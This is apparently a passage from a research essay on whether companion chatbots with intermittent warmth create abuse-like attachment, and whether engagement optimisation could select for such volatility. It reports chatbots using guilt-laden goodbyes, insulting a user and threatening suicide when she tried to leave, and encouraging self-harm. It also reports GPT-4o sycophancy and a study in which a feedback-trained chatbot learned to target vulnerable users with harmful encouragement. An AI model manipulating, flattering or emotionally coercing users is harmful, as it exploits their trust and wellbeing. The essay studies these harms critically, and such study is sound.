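| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 | 60.2 |
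| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 | 47.9 |
| Neediness: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 | 70.0 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. Withholding information worked best by a wide margin. Neediness worked least well, but only slightly worse than complaining that the person was leaving too soon. The paper's headline claim that manipulative goodbyes increase engagement up to 14-fold can only refer to the number of messages, since time rose about sixfold and words sevenfold. People who got the neutral reply sent less than a quarter of a message on average, so even a few extra messages produce a large ratio. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds. The Harvard Gazette describes users staying longer "on the apps", but the experiment took place in the researchers' own app, and nobody has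 published the equivalent numbers for Replika or Character.AI.

Curiosity explained part of the effect of withheld information, since the obvious response to "one more thing" is to ask what it is. Anger explained some of the additional messages and words across all five tactics, but not the additional time, which suggests that people told Jessie off in short bursts. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Participants rated these feelings only after the chat, so annoying final messages could have affected the ratings.

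Politeness was probably another reason participants wrote back after a manipulative reply. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants did so. Participants repeated that they were leaving in 75% of these conversations and were polite about it in 43%. The experiment counts a kind second goodbye in answer to "Please don't leave" as greater engagement, even though the person is still leaving.

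A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether people become more susceptible the longer they talk to a chatbot. Withholding information worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. Neither is long enough for attachment to form, so a companion chatbot that someone had used for two months could have a very different effect, particularly if it appealed to guilt.

Restraint, neediness and pressure tactics each raised people's intention to quit, while withheld information and complaints about leaving too soon made no significant difference. These people only imagined using the app, but some participants in the first experiment reacted the same way unprompted. One wrote on Reddit that the chatbot "was suddenly possessive and clingy and it was so offputting".

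These results count slightly against the theory that intermittent warmth builds attachment. The replies that most resembled a volatile lover's kept people in the chat for about a minute and made others want to leave for good. The most effective reply wasn't hostile. But each participant got only one such reply, from a chatbot they had just started using, and traumatic bonding requires repeated mistreatment followed by kindness. De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone felt closer to Jessie or wanted to talk to the chatbot again the next day.

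### Agents that change their attitude

Japanese fans use the word *tsundere* for a character who is cold at first and affectionate later. In *TSUNDERE Interaction*, Tainaka, Kodama and colleagues (2021) proposed using such a character to change people's behaviour. Their system overlays a user's favourite avatar on a robot and tracks how well the user is concentrating. The avatar acts kindly as a reward and coldly as a punishment, so its warmth is intermittent but should clearly depend on the user's concentration. The paper sets out the concept and doesn't test whether anyone becomes attached to the avatar.

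Several robotics researchers have borrowed the idea, familiar from Aronson and Linder's experiment, that people prefer someone whose opinion of them improves. In *Impact of Robot Appearance and Attitude Changes on Human Impressions*, Kanazawa, Ayedoun and Tokumaru had robots of different appearances change their attitude while guiding people, to try to make the robots seem friendlier. In *Do you forgive past mistakes of virtual assistant?*, Yuasa had people use a virtual assistant that succeeded at two tasks and failed at one, and ran three sessions that differed in which task it failed. Yuasa's study varied the assistant's competence, and people may forgive a failed search more easily than an insult. Both studies measured impressions rather than attachment.

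*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) comes closest to testing a swing in tone within one message. In the study, 158 people imagined making questionable choices, such as ordering a burger and fries, and got advice from a chatbot. One version was blunt, another was polite, and a third let slip a disapproving remark, then corrected itself and offered a gentler suggestion. People found the slip more surprising, funnier and more engaging than steady politeness, which some thought dull, but it also annoyed them more and was less persuasive. As with the goodbyes, the less pleasant message got more of a reaction. It is unclear whether people would still find the slips funny after a month.

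People don't always react to coldness from a chatbot. In *Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research* (Skowron, Rank and colleagues, 2014), an early chatbot partly excluded one participant from a three-way conversation. The excluded participants didn't react significantly differently or rate the chatbot worse. In earlier tests of the same system, people noticed whether it was consistently positive, neutral or negative, and this affected how much they enjoyed the chat and how connected they felt. Modern companion chatbots are far more convincing, so being left out by one might well hurt more.

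### The missing trial

A trial that isolated inconsistency could find that it strengthens or weakens attachment. The research on variable schedules suggests that unpredictable warmth would keep people coming back, but studies of chatbot users often suggest that reliability does. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), an analysis of users' own accounts, concludes that chatbots' predictable positivity sustains intimacy and encourages compulsive use. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of how chatbots respond to emotional messages, draws on a theory that consistent, non-judgmental replies particularly appeal to anxiously attached people.

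The trial would be fairly easy to set up with Kirk and colleagues' dial. Each participant would have 20 conversations over four weeks, on one of three schedules.

| Group | Setting of the dial |
| --- | --- |
| Steady | 0.5 every day |
| Alternating | 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on |
| Random | Ten days at 1 and ten at 0, in shuffled order |

The average is 0.5 in all three groups. Shuffling a fixed set of days works better than tossing a coin each morning, because with a coin about a quarter of participants would get at most seven or at least 13 warm days. Everyone should also have a final conversation at 0.5 before answering questions about attachment. Otherwise, people whose last day was warm might be sadder to leave for that reason alone.

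Comparing steady and inconsistent chatbots can mislead even when their average settings are equal, because attachment peaks at a middle setting. Suppose a constant setting of 0 produces an attachment score of 40, a setting of 0.5 produces 46 and a setting of 1 produces 42. People who spent half their days at 0 and half at 1 would then score about 41, even if inconsistency had no effect of its own. That is five points below people kept at 0.5, so the trial would wrongly suggest that inconsistency weakens attachment.

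Comparing the alternating group with the random group avoids this problem, since both get the same daily settings in a different order. Testing whether inconsistency matters at all would require two more groups, one at a constant 0 and one at a constant 1. Their results would show what a mixture of the two settings should produce if people responded only to each day's warmth.

The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the standard formula is

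n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 people per group

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Five groups of this size total 1,960 people, slightly fewer than Kirk and colleagues recruited, although dropouts would increase the number needed. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people.

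The researchers should measure attachment and voluntary return separately. For attachment, besides asking the Friday question about sadness, they could give participants a mildly stressful task and then let them choose between their chatbot, an unfamiliar one and a person. That would partly meet Khan and Blagrove's demand for evidence that people seek out this particular partner for comfort. For voluntary return, the researchers would stop paying people to chat, leave the chatbot running at 0.5 for another month, and see who came back by checking its logs, which are more reliable than the self-reports in the word-game trial.

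If the random group became more attached than the alternating group, unpredictability would be the likely reason. If both groups were equally attached, and more attached than the constant groups' scores predicted, attachment would depend on the swings but not on their timing. If the random group came back more often without being more attached, the chatbot's warmth would be acting more as a reward that reinforces use, as food does for a pigeon, than as affection from a partner.

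When a chatbot's warmth changes only once a day, nothing the user writes can bring it back. A follow-up could make warm replies more likely after the user apologizes, and pair each participant with a second one who gets the same sequence of warm and cold replies regardless of what the second participant writes. Any difference within the pairs would come from whether warmth depended on what the participant wrote.

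### The ethics of making a chatbot moody

The trial would try to make some people more attached to a chatbot in a way that might be bad for them. Kirk and colleagues faced a milder version of this ethical problem. They obtained ethical approval and informed consent, gave participants a button to report harm and end the session, debriefed them every week, and explained the study's purpose at the end. Participants used the button only for technical faults, and 93% said they had enjoyed taking part.

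Consent would be harder for intermittent warmth, because telling people exactly how the chatbot's manner will change would spoil the random condition. Researchers could reasonably warn everyone that its manner may vary and sometimes seem cold, without revealing the schedule. Participants should also start with a new chatbot. Making someone's companion of two years turn cold every other day would be much crueller, as the distress over Replika's 2023 update shows.

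Settings between 0 and 1 would test affection that comes and goes, but not alternating kindness and harm. Adding insults would bring the trial closer to traumatic bonding and make it harder to justify. Researchers would probably, and rightly, screen out people with severe depression or a history of abuse, but this would remove some of the people most likely to be affected. A null result in healthy volunteers after four weeks of mild coldness wouldn't show that a cruel companion is harmless to an isolated person who has used it for a year.

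A positive result could also help companies that want to keep their users. De Freitas and colleagues point out that withholding information appeals to firms because it keeps people engaged without seeming to put them off, and any company can now read that. But a company with millions of users could run the steady-versus-random comparison on its own app and never publish it.

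## Where the comparison with abusive relationships holds and where it fails

Some users compare their companion chatbots to abusive partners, and a few of their accounts resemble the relationships that Dutton and Painter studied. The resemblance is closest in how people blame themselves and how hard they find it to leave. It is weakest on power and physical danger, because users can rewrite or delete the chatbot, and the chatbot can't physically hurt them.

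Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, collected some of the most detailed accounts. They held interviews of about an hour each with 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. The participants came from seven countries and used 14 services between them, including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT.

The worst account came from a 21-year-old woman who dated a Character.AI character for a few months. Another user had based it on a book character with a mental illness, but she didn't know the book. At first the companion seemed like a gentleman. Later it wrote things like "You look like an idiot." When she mentioned wearing a dress to a party, it told her to change because the dress didn't look good and would attract attention. When she tried to break up, it threatened to kill itself. She left, and is now scared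 to try another AI relationship.

### Kindness and cruelty in turn

Traumatic bonding requires kindness and cruelty to keep alternating, and this companion may have changed only once, from charming to cruel. Its sexual advances fit the theory better, because it made them while the user was describing an ordinary dinner, apologised when she told it to stop, and then started again.

Another woman's AI boyfriend usually comforted her and took her side, but it angrily blocked her when they argued, and she had to win it back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, so she often had to pay for more. Her account includes nearly everything that worries critics: affection, its withdrawal, effort to restore it, and revenue for the company. But it doesn't show that the company planned the arguments, since a message limit makes money from any long conversation.

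*Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) describes similar swings in a study of 582 posts about mental health on a Replika forum. One user's Replika switched rapidly between affection and hurtful remarks, such as that it no longer loved the user and could physically harm them. Harmful experiences outnumbered good ones by 218 to 144. But the researchers had searched for words such as "depressed" and "lonely", so these figures don't show how common harm is among Replika users.

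Neither study measured whether people became more attached after a companion mistreated them. In Chen and Hiniker's sample, three women besides the one who left described jealous or quarrelsome companions. All three were still in their relationships, as were seven of the other 12 participants, but these groups are far too small to compare.

### Who holds the power

In Dutton and Painter's theory, the abuser dominates someone who feels increasingly helpless. Chatbot users have powers that no abused partner has. On many apps they can edit a cruel reply, generate a different one or delete the character.

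These powers are more limited than they sound. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as likely to be from teenagers. One poster sometimes had to edit a chatbot's messages because its characters kept making advances and physically restraining the poster's own character. Editing can repair a scene, but only after the user has read the upsetting message. Another poster told a chatbot to stop, and it replied that it would continue.

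Regenerating replies could create a variable-ratio schedule, as can rewording a message to get past a filter. If Dana dislikes Theo's "You obviously don't need me" and asks for another version, Dana can stop at any time but can't control how many attempts it takes to get a kind reply.

The company has more lasting power than either the user or the character. It controls the price, the companion's memory and whether the companion exists. One of the posters Namvarpour and colleagues studied kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable, and another had a panic attack when they found the site down. Some copied their conversations to other accounts, but one wrote that a companion recreated on another service wouldn't feel like the same one.

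The large imbalance of power is mainly between the user and the company. In traumatic bonding, the same person hurts and comforts the victim. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users got corporate-sounding scripts in the middle of intimate conversations. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, some threatened to delete the app despite still having feelings for their companions. Laestadius and colleagues found, however, that users saw their Replikas as fellow victims of the developer, and one accused the company of "lobotomizing" lonely people's friends. A shared grievance might well strengthen a bond, but that process is different from growing attached to one's abuser.

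### Fear without physical danger

Reid and colleagues include a perceived threat to survival among the causes of a trauma bond. A chatbot can't hit anyone, follow them home, or carry out a threat to harm itself. The woman whose companion chatbot threatened suicide knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat still frightened her.

Her fear was partly for the companion, a pattern common in the Replika posts. One user felt guilty for not chatting enough and imagined the Replika sitting by her phone, waiting. When another explained a plan to delete the app, the Replika "began to cry". These users seem more like people looking after someone fragile than like frightened victims. Caring for something can create a bond even without cruelty or unpredictable rewards.

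Companion chatbots can put users in physical danger. Laestadius and colleagues found screenshots in which Replika encouraged suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. This danger is serious, but it comes from bad replies to people in crisis, whereas the theory of attachment to abusers concerns victims who cling to their abuser out of fear.

### Isolation from other people

Abusers often cut their victims off from friends and family, and some companions write as if they were trying to do the same. When one woman's parents opposed a trip to a concert, her companion suggested they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to always support her. Another woman's companion asked why she had "another man". When she began calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend", the companion responded a little more warmly.

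Other companions encourage users to seek human contact. In *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, one user describes sharing good news with a companion called Riku and being shocked when it replied that they should also meet real people and tell them about it.

Most lonely users in the Replika posts said they were lonely before they downloaded the app. Loneliness could explain both why someone becomes attached and why they tolerate bad treatment. Replika usually didn't start the isolation, but it may still deepen it. One post that Namvarpour and colleagues collected suggests how this could happen. The chatbot supplied most of what the user wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet the user's expectations.

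### The cost of leaving

A user can delete a companion in minutes, without having to find somewhere else to live or fear an attack. When users stay in distressing relationships with nothing substantial to stop them leaving, Laestadius and colleagues treat it as a sign of emotional dependence. The women in Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's study were in a similar position, since the researchers had excluded anyone kept in a relationship by threats or money.

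Giving up a chatbot can still be very hard emotionally. A man quoted in The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant With My Babies* calls his Replika his wife and insists he can't live happily without it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants planned to delete Replika after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her second-guess the decision. When she logged in several years later to take part in the study, it told her it had missed her. Character.AI warned users who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

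Difficulty leaving a companion is poor evidence that it has been abusive, because quitting seems to be hard even when the companion is pleasant. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* covers 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own use as addictive. In 28 of these, users rated cutting down or stopping as a strategy, and they found it helpful in 13 cases but not in the other 15.

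### Looking for what went wrong

Victims of abuse often look for its cause in their own behaviour, and some companion users do the same. After one software update, a Replika user concluded that "even their Replika" hated them. The user then learned from the forum that the update had affected everyone, and was thankful to have found out. An abused partner rarely gets such a clear explanation. Companies could prevent much of this self-blame by announcing changes in advance.

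Another user felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika by being negative around it, but couldn't delete it because it was their best friend. The user's theory is partly right, since chatbots tend to match the mood of the person writing to them. A user who knows this has a reason to treat each cold reply as a response to their own behaviour, even when an update or chance caused it.

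Some companions also keep demanding reassurance, and no answer satisfies them. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said good morning and told her companion she loved it, it would keep asking whether she meant it. "I kept swearing—but he just wouldn't believe me," she told them. It also accused her of being unfaithful because a male student was sitting next to her in a classroom scene. The comparison with a jealous partner holds well here. But she also returned to the same companion because she could count on it to agree with her about problems with her boyfriend.

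### When the user has chosen the cruelty

Some people want a cruel character. One person in the addiction study redownloaded a chatbot app in a doctor's waiting room to find a character who would torture them, and enjoyed the scene for 25 minutes. Another re-enacted distressing events from their life to cope. A teenager in Namvarpour and colleagues' sample found painful experiences easier to process through fictional scenarios. Role-play might help people who have been abused because this time they decide how the scene begins and ends, although these accounts can't show that it works as treatment.

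Cruelty that someone has requested isn't mistreatment in Dutton and Painter's sense. But a request counts as consent only if the user has some idea of what is coming and a reliable way to stop it. The woman with the Character.AI boyfriend didn't know that the book's character was disturbed, and the chatbot that ignored "stop" left its user without a reliable way to end the cruelty.

Someone can also consent to a scene and still have a problem with the habit. The person in the waiting room felt guilty and sick afterwards and uninstalled the app, which they had reinstalled earlier that day. A character the user chose can therefore still do harm, although counting every cruel character as abuse would exaggerate that harm.

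### Reliability as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that people bond with companion chatbots because the chatbots are always available and rarely judge them. One poster in the teenage sample described a chatbot as a friend, therapist and partner who never asked for anything in return. Others valued getting support without waiting for an appointment or a parent's permission.

Support is also the most common type of interaction that users describe. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions with companions from 248,830 Reddit posts, and 73% involved support. Signs of disruption to daily life were most common with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%), which suggests that heavy use doesn't require a volatile romantic relationship.

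The study's addiction figures call for caution, though, because the model counted very mild signs. As an example of two signs of addiction, the researchers cite a person who sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work.

The addiction study sorted its cases by what people were doing with the chatbot. It found 125 cases of immersion in fictional worlds, 86 of attachment to a companion and 13 of compulsive question-asking. People described escaping from their problems, customising characters and receiving constant validation. Unpredictable affection is not among the main attractions the study links to these types. The closest thing to an unpredictable reward came from someone hooked on AI search, who blamed the variety of new responses, which is unpredictability in information rather than warmth.

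Personality research gives some support to the same explanation. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) describes Yingjia Huang and Jianfeng Lan's survey of 103 Chinese users of companion apps. People who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and unstable moods, felt closer to their companions. The researchers think a predictable companion makes such people feel safe. One of the eight users they interviewed said, "He's always there, no matter what mood I'm in."

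But most people in the survey didn't feel very close to their companions. Many complained that the replies were formal or repetitive, and one person compared them to a customer-service script. Laestadius and colleagues cite a similar finding about Mitsuku, the older chatbot that people liked less over time. Its users failed to make friends with it partly because it was predictable.

These results fit together if people want predictable acceptance but not predictable conversation. A good friend is always pleased to hear from you and still surprises you with what they say. A companion chatbot could keep its warmth near +3 while varying its jokes, stories and opinions. Complaints about dull chatbots therefore don't show that users would prefer one that is sometimes cruel.

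However, the accounts don't rule out an effect of intermittent warmth, because people on a variable schedule may not notice that the schedule is keeping them in the relationship and might credit the kindness alone. The account of the woman whose companion both agreed with her and accused her of infidelity doesn't show whether she stayed because of the agreement, the alternation or both.

### Unpredictable machines and the appearance of a mind

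Unpredictability might also affect attachment by making a chatbot seem more like a person. In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested whether people attribute more of a mind to unpredictable machines. They reasoned that people want to understand and control what happens around them, and that beliefs, moods and intentions are familiar ways to explain puzzling behaviour.

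Adam Waytz later summarised the experiments in a 2013 book chapter, *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. In one study, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to think of them as having minds. That is only a correlation, but in three further studies people attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to ones that behaved predictably. Brain regions involved in thinking about other minds were also more active when people evaluated the unpredictable machines.

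Another experiment varied people's motivation instead of the machine. Everyone watched videos of a robot, and some were paid to predict what it would do. The paid participants saw it as more humanlike, which supports the idea that wanting to predict something encourages people to attribute a mind to it. In a further study, people who wrote about an object in human terms felt they understood it better and could predict it more easily. Waytz leaves open whether they actually could.

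In a 2011 study by Friederike Eyssel and colleagues, people who expected to meet a robot also saw it as more humanlike if they had been led to expect unpredictable behaviour. Bad treatment may have a similar effect. In experiments by Carey Morewedge, people playing games for money with an unknown partner were more likely to think the partner was an intentional agent rather than a computer when they lost or got an unfair share.

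If this carries over to companions, Dana might treat Theo's sulking as evidence of real feelings, whereas a steadily cheerful Theo would seem more like software. The psychologist Lasana Harris (2020) points out that attributing a malfunction to a mind also helps people feel in control, because they can try to anticipate what the machine will do next. Dana might try to work out what had upset Theo and apologise for it, which is how self-blame might begin.

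The effect may be smaller with companion chatbots because their names, faces and emotional language already make them seem fairly humanlike before they do anything unexpected. Their users also have other explanations for unexpected behavior, such as filters and updates. None of the experiments above used a companion chatbot or measured attachment.

Seeing a mind in a chatbot also differs from becoming attached to it. Participants in *She's Like a Person but Better* formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots had "real" human qualities. People can also see a mind in a machine without liking it any better. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Nicholas Epley, who worked on the 2010 study, gives the example of people who attribute a mind to a car that won't start and then get angry at it.

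## Whether optimizing for engagement would select for volatility

A company that keeps any change that increases use could end up with a volatile companion chatbot by accident, but no published experiment has shown a chatbot learning volatility this way. Chatbots trained on users' reactions have mostly become more agreeable. But most of that training scored one reply at a time, so it is weak evidence about what training on longer-term objectives would produce.

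### How companies select a chatbot's behaviour

The simplest method is to train on ratings of single replies. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or paid raters pick the better of two replies. The company then usually trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a possible reply given the conversation so far. The chatbot can write several replies each time and send only the one with the highest predicted rating. Or the company can adjust the chatbot's internal numbers to make highly rated replies more likely.

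A reward model can also predict what users will do, such as whether they will reply, how long they will keep chatting or whether they will return within a week. This is what people usually mean by optimizing for engagement.

Companies use A/B tests to choose between whole versions of a chatbot. They randomly give some users the new version and others the old one, and release the new one if it does better on their chosen measure. An A/B test could favour a volatile chatbot that nobody had trained to be volatile. For instance, an unrelated change might make the new version moodier, and it might win because the moodiness led users to send more messages.

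On apps like Character.AI, users also contribute to the selection by choosing which characters to talk to. Obsessive and violent characters are overrepresented among the popular ones, but their descriptions may attract people who don't find their behaviour engaging enough to stay.

Popular characters can affect training too, because they supply more of the conversations that companies train on. Meta limits this effect for the characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that no character may supply more than 3% of the conversations selected for training.

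### Why ratings of single replies favour flattery

Suppose that users rate Theo's warm replies 0.8 on average and cold replies 0.2, but that a cold reply makes later warmth more welcome, so each warm reply after it gets 0.95. Training on single replies compares the options at each point in the conversation. The warm reply scores higher whether or not a cold one came before it, so the training removes the cold replies. The cold reply gets no credit for raising later ratings, because the extra 0.15 is counted only toward the warm replies that follow.

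Adding up the ratings of several replies can reverse the result:

| Later warm replies included | Total if Theo is always warm | Total if Theo is cold once, then warm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 9.7 |

The cold reply lowers total engagement by 0.6 and each later reply adds 0.15, so coldness produces a net gain only if its effect lasts for at least five later replies and the objective includes them. If users forgot the quarrel after two replies, no objective would favour coldness, however many replies it included.

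Training for attachment over a month might make an effusive chatbot calmer rather than more volatile, because attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial peaked at a constant, moderately warm setting.

Single-reply training can reward coldness directly if it counts whether the user answers a reply rather than whether they liked it. In the goodbye experiments, needy and possessive replies got more messages than a neutral one. A reward model that predicts whether users will answer could therefore favour clinging when users try to leave and affection the rest of the time. The chatbot's warmth would then depend on whether the user stayed, even though the training scored each reply only on whether it got an answer, regardless of its effect on later exchanges.

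### What else volatility would need

Even with a long objective, the software needs some record of how the relationship has been going to time a cold spell well. Without one, training could still make a chatbot cold at random, but it couldn't fit the coldness to a particular user. Early systems had very little of this record. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model for the companion app Chai that took in only the last 256 word fragments of a conversation, or about 200 words. If Theo had sulked the previous evening, those 200 words would usually not have included the quarrel. Current models can take in far more.

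Cold replies also have to occur often enough for training to reinforce them. Chai's software generated four replies and sent the best one. If each reply had a 1-in-20 chance of being cold, about 19% of these sets would include a cold one, but if the chance were 1 in 1,000, only 0.4% would. Even at 1 in 20, three replies in a row would all be cold by chance only about once in 8,000 tries. A character instructed to be jealous, such as Ani, would produce many more cold replies that training could reinforce.

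Finally, if volatility drives people away, optimizing for engagement would select for it only if the company's measure of success undercounts the people who leave. In the goodbye experiments, possessive replies made people more inclined to quit, which suggests that volatility does drive people away, but the experiments tested only brief conversations.

### Minutes per day and minutes per lifetime

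Consider a steady chatbot that holds users for 20 minutes a day and loses 5% of them each week, and a volatile one that holds users for 28 minutes a day and loses 10%. If churn stays constant, the average user stays for one week divided by the weekly churn, so

expected lifetime minutes = daily minutes × 7 ÷ weekly churn

| | Steady chatbot | Volatile chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per user per day | 20 | 28 |
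| Weekly churn | 5% | 10% |
| Average stay | 20 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Expected lifetime minutes | 2,800 | 1,960 |

The volatile chatbot gets 40% more daily minutes but 30% fewer lifetime minutes. Lifetime minutes would be equal if the volatile chatbot's churn were 7%, because 28 × 7 ÷ 0.07 is also 2,800. If its churn were lower than that, even a company that counted lifetime minutes correctly would benefit from volatility. Nobody has published the churn of volatile companions, so we don't know whether a real one's would be above or below 7%.

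A company could take a long time to discover that it had picked the wrong version. If 1,000 people started using each chatbot on the same day, the volatile group would spend more total time chatting each day for about six weeks, despite losing users. Its cumulative chat time would stay ahead for about four months.

Companies often decide much faster than that. Meta's tests lasted seven days and used two main measures. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all during the test. Engagement breadth is how regularly people used it, averaged over everyone given that version. Breadth therefore falls when people quit, but few quit within a week. If people used both chatbots daily until they quit, and departures were spread evenly over the week, the volatile chatbot would raise depth by 36% and lower breadth by only 2.6%. A manager could easily choose the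 volatile chatbot based on those results.

The loss would be much larger in the long run. An app that gained 1,000 users a week would level off at about 20,000 users with the steady chatbot and 10,000 with the volatile one. Volatility would especially hurt an app with a flat monthly fee, because each subscriber would pay for half as long. An app funded by adverts would lose less, and its developers might not notice the loss if they judged each version on a week of use.

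### Longer sessions and return visits

Companies have known for years that longer conversations don't always bring people back. In 2014 Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot that gained hundreds of millions of users, mainly in Asia. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that the developers optimized it for the number of exchanges per session, which reached an average of 23. They averaged this number over one to six months because replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation while making people less likely to start another.

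An average per session still leaves out the sessions lost when users quit, so the developers also tracked the number of active users. With these fairly long-term goals, they chose a persona that was "always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate". In one sample conversation, XiaoIce tells a user "you won't understand anyway" and offers a hug shortly afterwards, but this is closer to teasing than hostility. The developers picked the persona themselves after studying human conversations, so the choice shows what they expected to work over several months. It isn't evidence that optimization would have found the same persona.

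*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar conflict among users of Zo, another Microsoft chatbot. The tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer of them, and the tenth with the most sessions had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, and some people may prefer one long conversation to ten short ones.

Chai's experiments are better evidence because they randomly assigned new users to different reward models and followed them for 30 days. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one.

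| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model, and the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. Avoiding replies that people rejected lengthened conversations much less than choosing replies that kept them talking, but it seems to have improved retention about twice as much. Irvine and colleagues found something similar with star ratings. Steering away from one- and two-star replies lengthened conversations by about 10%, while aiming for the top rating of four stars made no clear difference.

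If people tend to reject cold replies, training against rejections would make a chatbot steadier as well as better at keeping users. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't record how warm the rejected replies were. Many may have been repetitive or nonsensical, since the underlying model was small and old.

The most relevant recent work comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make 39 predictions about users, such as whether they would agree with the chatbot, report an insight or return within seven days. They then used different sets of these predictions to choose among possible replies in simulated conversations, and used a separate model to estimate how many users would return.

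Choosing replies only for their effect on return visits raised estimated retention by 0.78 percentage points. Using a mixture of 26 predictions raised it by 1.54 points, and choosing only for the user's agreement raised it by 1.47, or 95% as much as the mixture. Choosing only for return visits worked poorly because the predicted chance of a return was almost the same for every candidate reply, since many things besides a single reply affect whether someone comes back.

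Any benefit of a cold spell would come days later and be hard to trace back to the cold replies, which is a serious obstacle to a chatbot learning volatility. The benefit of agreeing with someone usually shows up in their next message. A company that trains for return visits and finds the signal too faint may therefore add quicker signals, as Slingshot did, and many of those favour agreeableness. Slingshot's mix of signals rewarded appreciation and agreement and penalized complaints, disagreement and abandoned sessions.

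The company then trained a version of Ash on the mixture and compared it with the existing version for three weeks, with about 6,700 users on each. The share of users who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Sessions became 19% shorter, and total time in conversation didn't change detectably. Users also expressed more positive emotion and appreciation. So a chatbot can bring more people back without making them chat longer or, apparently, making them unhappy. But Zhu and colleagues didn't report how much the chatbot's warmth varied, so the test can't rule out an increase in volatility.

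The simulated results deserve less trust than the live ones. When the researchers compared their simulations with 43 earlier live comparisons, they agreed on the direction of the effect 65% of the time. One training method produced a chatbot that scored among the highest on estimated retention even though about 70% of its words were "later". The retention estimates could also be wrong about a cruel chatbot.

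### Flattery and the users who reward something worse

The best-known failure of training on user reactions is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. People who tried the update in A/B tests liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was "slightly off".

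OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The episode fits the example of Theo's ratings well. Quick ratings made the chatbot flatter people more, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. Users did experience a sudden change in tone when OpenAI restored the old version, but this happened because the company was correcting a mistake, not because the ratings had selected for it.

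Meta's chatbots also became more positive over 15 versions, as the share of test replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The training optimized only the last reply in each conversation. Its main reward came from paid raters' choices between replies, while predictions of whether users would continue chatting or give a thumbs-up helped select training examples. Training on single replies should raise average positivity, but that average doesn't measure steadiness. The other 40% of replies could have been neutral, sad or hostile, and Nie and colleagues don't report how much sentiment changed within conversations.

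They do report that the share of replies violating a character's description fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. This should make an affectionate character less likely to turn cold by accident, but it should also make a jealous character more consistently jealous.

Training on ratings can produce more than flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which the "users" were language models instructed to react in particular ways. In one set of conversations, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. Even when only 2% of users gave positive ratings for encouraging the harmful behaviour, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving sensible advice to almost everyone else. It identified the users to encourage from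 clues in the conversation, such as signs that they were gullible or depended heavily on the therapist.

The chatbot had almost never encouraged harmful behaviour before the training, but it learned to do so within a few rounds. So even if a safety-trained chatbot is rarely cold, optimizing it for engagement could still teach it to be cold to users if coldness increased engagement.

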